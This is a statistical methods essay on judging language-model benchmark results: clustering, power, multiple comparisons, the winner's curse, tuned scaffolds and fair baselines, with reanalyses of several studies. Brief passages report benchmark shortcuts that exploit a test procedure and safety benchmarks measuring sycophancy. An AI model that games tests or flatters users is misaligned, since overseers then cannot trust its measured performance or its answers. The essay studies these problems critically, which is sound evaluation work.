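If tasks in a group vary together, the standard error grows because their deviations add up before squaring, whereas the deviations of independent tasks tend to cancel.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* applied the clustering correction to real scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error.

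When nobody has labelled the groups, prompts can be grouped by similarity of meaning. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) did this for four sets of attacks on language models in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They concluded that standard methods overestimate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

SkillsBench also has families of related tasks, including three on running electricity grids and two on the economic effects of shocks, so one misunderstanding could affect every task in a family.

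### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false positive. If *D* is the share of tasks on which the two conditions disagree and *g* is the true gain, the number of tasks needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *g*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false positive rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With disagreement on 20% of tasks, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 tasks. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed, so a 10-point gain takes about 160 tasks and a 2.5-point gain about 2,500. On 87 tasks with one run per condition, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is about 13 points.

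Miller's version of the formula replaces *D* with the variance of the gain across tasks plus the run noise divided by the number of runs. Repeated runs therefore reduce the number of tasks needed, but further runs help little once the remaining run noise is small compared with the variance across tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate the number of runs needed on a fixed set of tasks. At their median run-to-run noise, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 issues, but the result might not hold on other issues.

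### A worked case: HEAT-24

Many published comparisons are far smaller than this. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested whether stronger models need less guidance from their harness, using six models, three harnesses and 24 small file-handling tasks, with one run per combination. The "light" harness was a two-line prompt. "Balanced" added a four-step procedure and a list of allowed files, and "strict" added six stages, success criteria and checking instructions.

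Cho concluded that strict instructions hurt the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash but suited Qwen3.5-122B, which reasons at length before answering. The paper reports totals without task-by-task results, so the exact number of disagreements is unknown. The totals leave only a few possibilities, however, which give these *p*-values:

| Model and harnesses compared | Tasks solved (of 24) | Possible splits of disagreements | Exact *p* |
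|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, light and balanced | 23 and 14 | 9–0 or 10–1 | 0.004 or 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, light and strict | 23 and 16 | 7–0 or 8–1 | 0.016 or 0.039 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, strict and balanced | 22 and 18 | 4–0, 5–1 or 6–2 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, strict and light | 22 and 21 | 1–0, 2–1 or 3–2 | 1.0 |

Qwen3.5-122B solved only one more task with the strict harness than with the light one, which is no evidence of a difference. The strict harness's four-task lead over the balanced one could also be luck. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 23 tasks to 14 is too large to dismiss as noise. Cho's error labels support this, since all ten failures under the balanced harness were answers in the wrong format.

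The usual confidence interval is also unsuitable for scores near 100% on 24 tasks. For a score of 23 out of 24, it extends from 88% to an impossible 104%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 80% to 99% with the light harness and 39% to 76% with the balanced one. For Qwen3.5-122B, it is 69% to 96% with the light harness and 74% to 98% with the strict one. Cho labels his intervals Wilson, but they come from the wider Clopper–Pearson method.

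Comparing such intervals by eye does not test the gain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Wilson interval with the strict harness (47% to 82%) overlaps the one with the light harness, yet the paired test finds a difference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were also concentrated, in two of the six task categories, whose eight tasks required answers in JSON. Between the light and strict harnesses, its score on those tasks fell from 8 to 1, while it solved 15 of the other 16 tasks both times. Treating each category as a cluster raises the standard error of the 29-point drop from about 10 points to 17 or 18. Six clusters are too few for a precise figure, but the drop is clearly better evidence about tasks that demand a strict output format than about tasks in general.

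*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when each system has only one run, a small *p*-value describes the two observed runs and does not establish that the methods differ. This is too strong if chance affects each task separately, because that produces disagreements in both directions, which the paired test allows for. The warning is right about anything that affects a whole run. In HEAT-24, a provider's daily usage limit left half of one model's outputs empty under the strict harness. Cho noticed and reran them, but a subtler fault could have looked like an effect of the harness.

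Cho calls the results preliminary, asks for at least three runs per combination, and says that the distinction between chat and reasoning models emerged only after the data had been seen. That distinction is also a claim that two models respond differently, which needs its own test. The paper still recommends the strict harness for reasoning models on every category of task. Extra runs would not fix the shortage of tasks. If a harness truly helped on 20% of tasks and hurt on none, the exact test would detect that 20-point gain only about a third of the time with 24 tasks and one run each.

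### Several tests at once

HEAT-24 allows 18 comparisons between harnesses, three for each model. At a threshold of 0.05, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive across all 18 tests (the family-wise error rate) is higher.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests. In 19% of 2,000 repetitions, at least one test gave a false positive. The rate would have been about 26% if the tests had been independent, but they were correlated because each model appeared in three of them.

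The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It lowered the false positive rate to 4% in the simulation. The Holm correction also keeps the rate within 5% and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Another option is a single test of whether any of the models differ, which gave a false positive 5% of the time.

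The correction also changes results on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a mixed-effects model, which analyses all the scores together.

For the 18 comparisons in HEAT-24, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0028. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 23 tasks with the light harness to 14 with the balanced one narrowly misses this threshold on the exact test. The mid-*p* value is 0.002 if the one task it failed with the light harness also failed with the balanced one, and 0.006 if not. The clearest effect in the study is for the small model Qwen3.5:2B, which solved no tasks with the light harness, 14 with the balanced one and 1 with the strict one. Both differences from the balanced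 harness are significant at the corrected threshold, whichever task it solved with the strict harness.

A researcher who runs 18 tests and reports the significant ones needs to correct for multiple comparisons. No correction is needed for a single comparison that was named in advance and is the only one tested. For the 18 gains in SkillsBench, the Bonferroni correction raises the gain needed for significance from about 8.6 points to about 13.

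## Reporting the best model, prompt or subset

A second problem with reporting only the largest of the 18 gains in SkillsBench is that this gain will tend to shrink when someone measures it again. Each measured gain is the true gain plus some error, and the model with the largest measured gain probably had an error in its favour. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How good the best result looks by chance

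If several results have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the best one exceeds that value on average by an amount that depends only on the standard error and the number of results. The table gives this excess in standard errors, and in points for a standard error of 4.5 points, close to that of a SkillsBench row.

| Number of results | Best minus true value (standard errors) | The same in points | Best minus worst (standard errors) |
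|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.8 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.2 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 | 3.08 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 8.2 | 3.64 |
| 36 | 2.12 | 9.5 | 4.24 |

If a scaffold does nothing and a team tests it on ten models, the best model will, on average, show a gain of about 7 points. There is a 22% chance that at least one model will show a statistically significant improvement.

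The overestimate is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they are when every model is tested on the same tasks. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the 7-point overestimate to about 5 points. Real differences between the models also reduce it, because the best result is then more likely to come from a model that truly gained more. According to Arbuzov (2026) in *Decision System Engineering*, if real differences account for a share λ of the variance in the scores, the overestimate is √(1 − λ) times its value for equal models.

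The largest gain in SkillsBench was GLM 5.1's 25.7 points. If all 18 configurations had truly gained the average of 16.6 points, with independent errors of about 4.2 points, the largest measured gain would still have been about 24 points.

### Where the selection happens

A difference reported as "up to" some number is the largest one found. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds for a single model, taken from a leaderboard with many models and scaffolds. The difference is smaller in its other example, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

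Choosing among prompt wordings has the same effect, as in EmotionPrompt's use of the best of 11 sentences. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that even if several prompts are equally good, the one that scores highest on a set of labelled texts probably happened to suit those texts.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured how much of a best prompt's gain could be luck. It compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt and simulated how large the best gain would be if none of the 36 were better. It scored each prompt by the model's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times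 the chance level, and two prompts were significantly better than the starting one.

Reporting only the best of several runs also inflates a score. At the median noise between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured (1.5 points), the best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points above the average.

A team can also report only its best benchmark or category of tasks. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite an agent's harness over many rounds. The harness written by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 34.8 points on search tasks, 7.9 on general agent tasks, 1.3 on office tasks and 16.1 overall. Reporting a gain of "up to 34.8 points" would be accurate, but it would describe only the search tasks.

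A team that tries four wordings on five benchmarks with three runs each has 60 results to choose from. If all 60 had the same true value and independent errors, the best would be about 2.3 standard errors above that value on average. Readers can allow for this only if the team reports how many results it had.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test tasks

Selection is harder to see when it happens during development. A developer who changes a scaffold, checks the benchmark score and keeps the changes that help is choosing the best of many versions, even if the final paper describes only one.

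Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies of harness evolution for searching on the same benchmark tasks they used for the final score. They ran one such method for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and let it see the test results. Averaged over three models, the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, the method scored 79.0% and the original harness scored 82.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from having more attempts.

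Other experiments have found the same kind of drop on new tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), 115 of 162 optimisation runs ended with a test score below the best score seen during the search, though the paper cautions that the test tasks may have differed from the search tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) had a language model propose several rewrites, kept the one that scored best on 8 to 256 examples, and then measured its gain on 600 separate examples. Across nine settings, a statistical model of the noise in the selection scores predicted how much of the measured gain was real.

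In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the models rewrote the harness using results from 160 tasks, and the final version then ran once on 448 others. All nine models scored 0.3 to 7.8 points lower on the new tasks than their average best-so-far score during development. Some of this drop came from scoring the last version of the harness rather than the best one, since later changes often made the harness worse.

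Testing on separate tasks does not catch every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on particular tasks from those that exploit something common to the whole benchmark, such as its test procedure. The second kind also works on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so the researchers changed the procedure as well as the tasks.

### The gap between best and worst

Some papers measure how much scaffolds matter by the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. This gap is never negative, so random error makes it positive on average even when all the scaffolds are equally good. For three equally good scaffolds with independent errors, the expected gap is about 1.7 times the standard error of a single score.

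A confidence interval for the gap therefore can't be read in the usual way. The bootstrap, for example, builds an interval by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the original set and recalculating the gap. Every recalculated gap is zero or more, and almost none are exactly zero, so the interval nearly always excludes zero.

The gap between the highest and lowest of three numbers equals half the sum of their three pairwise differences, ignoring signs. If the true difference between two scaffolds is zero, the measured difference averages 0.8 times its standard error, ignoring its sign. Noise alone would therefore produce an average gap of 0.4 times the sum of the three standard errors. This calculation allows for all three scaffolds facing the same tasks, because it uses the standard errors of the differences.

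### The GAIA comparison

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) used the best-minus-worst gap as the main statistic of a preregistered study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. He tested five models on 53 level 1 questions and 86 harder level 2 questions from GAIA, which require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

He compared three scaffolds:

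- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater is a multi-agent scaffold. The same model plays three roles, in which it plans the work, carries it out with tools, and checks the answer, sending it back if necessary.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out in a fresh conversation.

ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two, which complicates comparisons with it. Each model made three attempts at each question with each scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255 runs.

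The paper's headline result is that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Claude Opus 4.7 at level 2 scored 83.7% with planner-actor-rater and 55.8% with ReAct. The size of this gap depends on how the analysis treats a software fault. During the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's published client software could not read, and the affected attempts ended early. Starace patched the software for the third attempt, but 314 records still carried the fault, all from Anthropic models running the two structured scaffolds.

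Starace reports the results both with these runs counted as failures and with them dropped. He drops them to isolate the effect of the scaffolds, since the fault arose in the provider's software. The table gives, in percentage points, both versions of the gap and the gap that noise alone would produce. The noise gap is calculated from his pairwise intervals with the faulty runs counted as failures.

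| Level | Model | Gap, faulty runs counted as failures | Gap, faulty runs dropped | Gap expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
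| 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Counting the faulty runs as failures halves Opus's gap at level 2 to 14 points, and the largest gap in the study is then Haiku's 23 points at level 1. But counting them also widens Opus's gap at level 1 from 2.9 to 12.6 points, because ReAct, which never hit the fault, was Opus's best scaffold at that level.

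For Opus at level 2, the gap between planner-actor-rater and ReAct is probably between 14 and 28 points. Of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs, 43 hit the fault. Counting these as failures is too harsh, since some would have succeeded. Dropping them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the other runs, which is doubtful if the fault was more common on harder questions. If they had succeeded at ReAct's rate of 55.8%, the gap would be about 23 points. Rerunning those 43 attempts would resolve the uncertainty.

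All 30 of Starace's intervals for the gap exclude zero (ten combinations of model and level, each analysed in three ways). For GPT-5.5 at level 1, the interval runs from 1.3 to 11.9 points, although the gap is slightly smaller than noise alone would produce. No pairwise comparison between scaffolds shows a difference for that model at either level. Starace calls GPT-5.5's level 2 result borderline because the interval narrowly excludes zero.

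His first hypothesis was that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more at level 1. Even if all three scaffolds were equally good for every model, a rough calculation gives about a one-in-three chance that noise would produce a gap that large in at least one of the five models. But noise is very unlikely to explain the result for Haiku, where planner-then-executor scored 23 points below each of the other scaffolds and the intervals for both differences are far from zero.

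The study also gives good evidence that scaffold effects differ between language models. Starace fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the scaffold, the language model and the difficulty of the question. Letting the scaffold's effect vary by language model gave a highly significant improvement in fit in all three analyses. With faulty runs counted as failures, the test statistic was 83 on 8 degrees of freedom (*p* < 0.0001). The test treats the three attempts at a question as more independent than they are, but dividing the statistic by three, as if each question had been tried only once, would still give a *p*-value of about 0.0005.

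Starace had predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would beat ReAct at level 2. Its advantage was clear only for Anthropic models:

| Model | Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct at level 2, faulty runs counted as failures (95% interval) | Faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +11.2 (2.3 to 20.2) | +19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +9.7 (−0.4 to 19.8) | +22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +14.0 (6.2 to 22.1) | +27.9 |
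| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 (−1.2 to 12.8) | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 (−5.8 to 9.3) | +1.6 |

With the faulty runs dropped, the intervals for all three Anthropic models exclude zero. Gemini also benefited from a structured scaffold, though a different one was better for it than ReAct: planner-then-executor, by 16.7 points.

Starace also predicted that planner-then-executor would have a larger advantage on questions that involve reading files. Of the ten combinations, only Opus at level 1 supported this, and the effect disappeared when he dropped the faulty runs. Four combinations showed the opposite. Because he had committed to reporting all ten, readers can see that the positive result was an exception.

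### Correcting the best result

The simplest correction is to choose the winner on some tasks and score it on others. With 87 tasks, a team could find the model with the largest gain on 44 of them and report that model's gain on the other 43. Luck on the first set doesn't affect scores on the second, so selection no longer inflates the estimate. However, halving the number of tasks raises the standard error by about 41% and makes the choice less reliable. Cross-fitting recovers some precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two estimates.

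Shrinkage uses all the tasks and pulls each result towards the average of the group. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give a standard version, in which each result keeps this share of its distance from the mean:

share kept = variance of true values / (variance of true values + squared standard error)

The SkillsBench gains have a variance of 38.7. Based on the rough standard errors from the earlier calculation, about 17 of this is noise and about 21 reflects real differences. Shrinking the gains toward their mean would then leave GLM 5.1 with 55% of its distance from the mean, lowering its gain from 25.7 to 21.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's gain would rise from 4.1 to 8.4. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest, and that the variance of the true values is hard to estimate from a small group.

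A third method uses the bootstrap to estimate how much the selection itself inflates the winner's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) developed a version for leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They draw *m* tasks at random, allowing repeats, from a benchmark with *N* tasks, where *m* is less than *N*. They find the model that scores best on this sample and record how much higher its score is there than on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(*m*/*N*), because scores on smaller samples are noisier. Subtracting the result from the leader's score gives the corrected score. They keep *m* below *N* because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws *N* tasks, is unreliable when the leaders are nearly tied.

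Xu and colleagues applied this to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, each a model in a particular scaffold. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The method estimates that their scores were 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's 500 tasks can't reliably rank the leading group of 13 entries.

During 2025, the record on this leaderboard rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because each previous record was also inflated and the 0.9-point estimate of inflation comes from a later, larger set of entries. Testing a particular record would require a paired comparison with the one it replaced.

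Xu and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated leaderboards with known true scores. The table gives the average error in the winner's score, which measures bias, and the root mean squared error, which also reflects how much the estimates vary.

| Correction | Average error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
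| Smaller-sample bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Splitting removed the most bias, but its estimates varied more. Shrinkage did little here, probably because the leaderboard includes many weak entries. These entries increase the estimated spread of the true scores, so the formula treats most of the leader's advantage as real.

The smaller-sample bootstrap can also overcorrect. In a test with two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. It accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks, not for differences between runs or for developers tuning their scaffolds to the benchmark.

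For gains across models, the same procedure would resample the tasks, recalculate every model's gain and pick the largest each time. This requires results for each task, which SkillsBench has published.

### When the maximum is the right quantity

Whether to correct a maximum depends on how it will be used. Suppose scaffold A truly solves 60% of tasks and scaffold B 62%, but A scores 64% in a test and B scores 61%. Someone who picks A will overestimate its performance by 4 points. The 64% is also 2 points above the true performance of B, the best scaffold. The other 2 points are the regret, the performance lost by choosing A instead of B. Berman and colleagues show that the first quantity is always the sum of the other two, and that a correction that suits one of the three can be wrong for another.

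A user who only needs to pick a scaffold can generally take the one with the highest raw score. Correcting the scores doesn't help, because regret depends only on which scaffold the user picks. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, ranking by raw score worked best. A user who also needs to know how well the chosen scaffold will perform should correct its score. In the simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate when the options were close, while the raw score was good enough when one was clearly better. The simulations used two options and at most 100 participants, so they are only a rough guide for benchmarks.

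Sometimes evaluators want to know the best a model can do. Safety evaluators ask this about dangerous abilities, since other people may find a better scaffold than they did. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, treats its published results as lower bounds for this reason.

As an estimate of what a model can do with the best scaffold, the highest score among the scaffolds tested has two errors. Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes it too high, and leaving out better scaffolds makes it too low. Choosing a scaffold on some tasks and scoring it on others removes the first error. The result is a cautious estimate, because the chosen scaffold can't truly be better than the best one. Starace's decision to drop the faulty runs also makes more sense when the goal is to estimate what the model can do, since a bug in client software doesn't limit that.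 Someone deciding whether to use the same software would want those failures counted.

The best of several attempts is a fair measure if the user can recognise a correct answer. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, making five attempts and using the tests to pick a successful one raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 82.0%. When the model had to choose among its own five answers without the tests, the rate rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%.

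## What the scaffold is compared with

In the Terminal-Bench experiments, the evolved harness, given five attempts at each task, scored higher than the original harness given one attempt but lower than the original harness given five. Giving the original harness fewer attempts lowers its score on every model, so testing more models wouldn't show which comparison is fair.

### A handicap that every model shares

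A measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + baseline handicap + random error

The true gain is the scaffold's gain over a fair baseline, and the handicap is how far the actual baseline falls short of a fair one. Random errors differ between models and tend to cancel in an average. The handicap comes from the experiment's design, so it usually shifts every model's measured gain in the same direction and doesn't cancel.

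Suppose a scaffold has no effect, but an unfair comparison lowers every model's baseline score by 5 points. Each model's measured gain has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the errors are independent.

| Models tested | Expected average gain | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −3.8 to +13.8 |
| 5 | +5 | +1.1 to +8.9 |
| 18 | +5 | +2.9 to +7.1 |

With one model, the interval would usually include the true gain of zero. With 18 models, it would almost always exclude zero, and about 16 of the models would appear to improve. Agreement among models is good evidence against luck, which varies from model to model, but it can't rule out a cause that all the models share.

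Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses data from Choi and colleagues on debate, a scaffold in which copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the debaters' first answers, given before they read each other's, was correct 74.7% of the time. The debate needed the same first answers plus the revisions, yet scored 3.1 points lower than the vote. The single-answer baseline was therefore 7.6 points weaker than the vote.

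### More attempts, calls or tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies of multi-agent scaffolds, five of which reported both a single answer and a vote among several answers. The vote beat the single answer in 64 of 72 combinations of study, model and benchmark, by 3.6 points on average. Of the 123 multi-agent results that beat a single answer, 53 failed to beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 had beaten the single answer by clearly more than noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions don't show how often such gains disappear in the wider literature.

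*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matched the token use of each method more closely. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question, calculated how accurate a vote among any number of them would be, and plotted that accuracy against the tokens used. This gave a voting baseline at the exact token count of each of seven methods, including planning, self-criticism and debate. The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting with the same number of tokens. In ten of them, the method was reliably worse, though only two of those results remained significant after correction for all 36 tests.

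In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. They limited the tokens that models could use for reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two question sets.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent (%) | Five multi-agent designs (%) |
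|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 28.0 to 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 33.3 to 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 to 42.3 |

The multi-agent designs led only at the smallest limit, where Tran and Kiela say that neither approach produced useful reasoning. But when the researchers corrupted the input by replacing 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence did clearly better than a single agent.

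An equal token limit doesn't guarantee equal token use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about twice as many reasoning tokens in the sequential team as it did alone. The team still did worse, solving 72 questions that the single agent missed but missing 124 that the single agent solved.

Other work shows that some teams do help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, prompts and maximum number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst scored 17.0%, compared with the single agent's 56.8%.

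*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro. Mixture-of-agents, in which further model calls combine several answers into one, beat voting by 2.7 points. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on the same benchmark with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens (interval 2.8 to 11.8), and debate scored 1.5 points below, with an interval that included zero. The two studies used different setups, so the advantage of combining answers may depend on the models.

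### A tuned scaffold against an untuned prompt

Developers usually spend weeks improving their scaffold and a few minutes writing the baseline prompt. A poor baseline prompt leaves a lot of room for improvement. In EmotionPrompt, for example, the machine-written prompts scored far below the human-written ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that a multi-agent method by Ke and colleagues beat its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it. In a later audit, it scored 2.4 points below its baseline. Part of this reversal could come from the auditors, since people who didn't build a scaffold may set it up badly.

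*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) reports a small trial on tax decisions that also used a tuned baseline. The researchers improved a single agent's prompt on separate development cases, then compared it with versions that split the work among several agents. The best split version scored 83.0% and the tuned single agent 76.5%. With only 40 cases, the researchers couldn't rule out that a longer prompt explained the difference, and they called the result inconclusive, as their preregistered rule required.

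Even a large gain at equal cost can have several causes. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six programs that design agent teams automatically. The teams rarely beat a vote among five answers, although they cost up to ten times as much. The researchers then built a team by hand for a set of synthetic questions about investors' trades. It raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% with voting to 96.5% at a similar cost, so extra compute can't explain the gain. But they had tailored the team to this kind of question and used ordinary program code to coordinate the work and pick the final answer. The voting baseline had neither advantage.

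### Different tools and different token counts

If a scaffold includes a web browser and the baseline doesn't, every model may gain from browsing alone. Testing whether the scaffold's planning or checking helps requires giving the baseline the same browser. Starace's GAIA study had a milder version of this problem, since its ReAct baseline used different tools from the other two scaffolds.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares three complete harnesses, each with its own tools, using two models on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

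| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the harnesses' success rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. A table with only success rates would not show the difference in token use. The harnesses may also differ in how many tasks they solve. The interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, and 50 tasks are too few to detect most differences of that size.

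The 40-fold figure is also doubtful, because it relies on each harness's own token count. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That seems too few, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation at every turn, and Goose also loads a listing of the project's files. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. Counting tokens at the model provider would show whether the figure is right.

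*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a smaller difference in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. Over 642 programming tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

### When the scaffold changes the question

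*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The preregistered main experiment collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when called directly. Two scaffolds, ReAct and a version with a second agent as critic, each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for a negligible difference. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate model call, and combines the results in a final call. It lowered the rate by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

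Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered open questions and the final call had to turn their replies into a choice. To measure the effect, Gringras ran a version that gave every worker the options, on 100 bias questions and 100 misconception questions. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
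|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. This is a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from the changed format, because the new version also told workers to consider the options. The remaining 40% may come from splitting the question or from other wording in the scaffold. Gringras didn't run this test on the other two benchmarks, so the 60% can't be applied to the overall drop of 7.3 points.

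A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. The gaps also can't explain the map-reduce losses by themselves, because on bias and misconceptions, models scored higher without options when they answered the whole question, but lower when map-reduce removed the options partway through.

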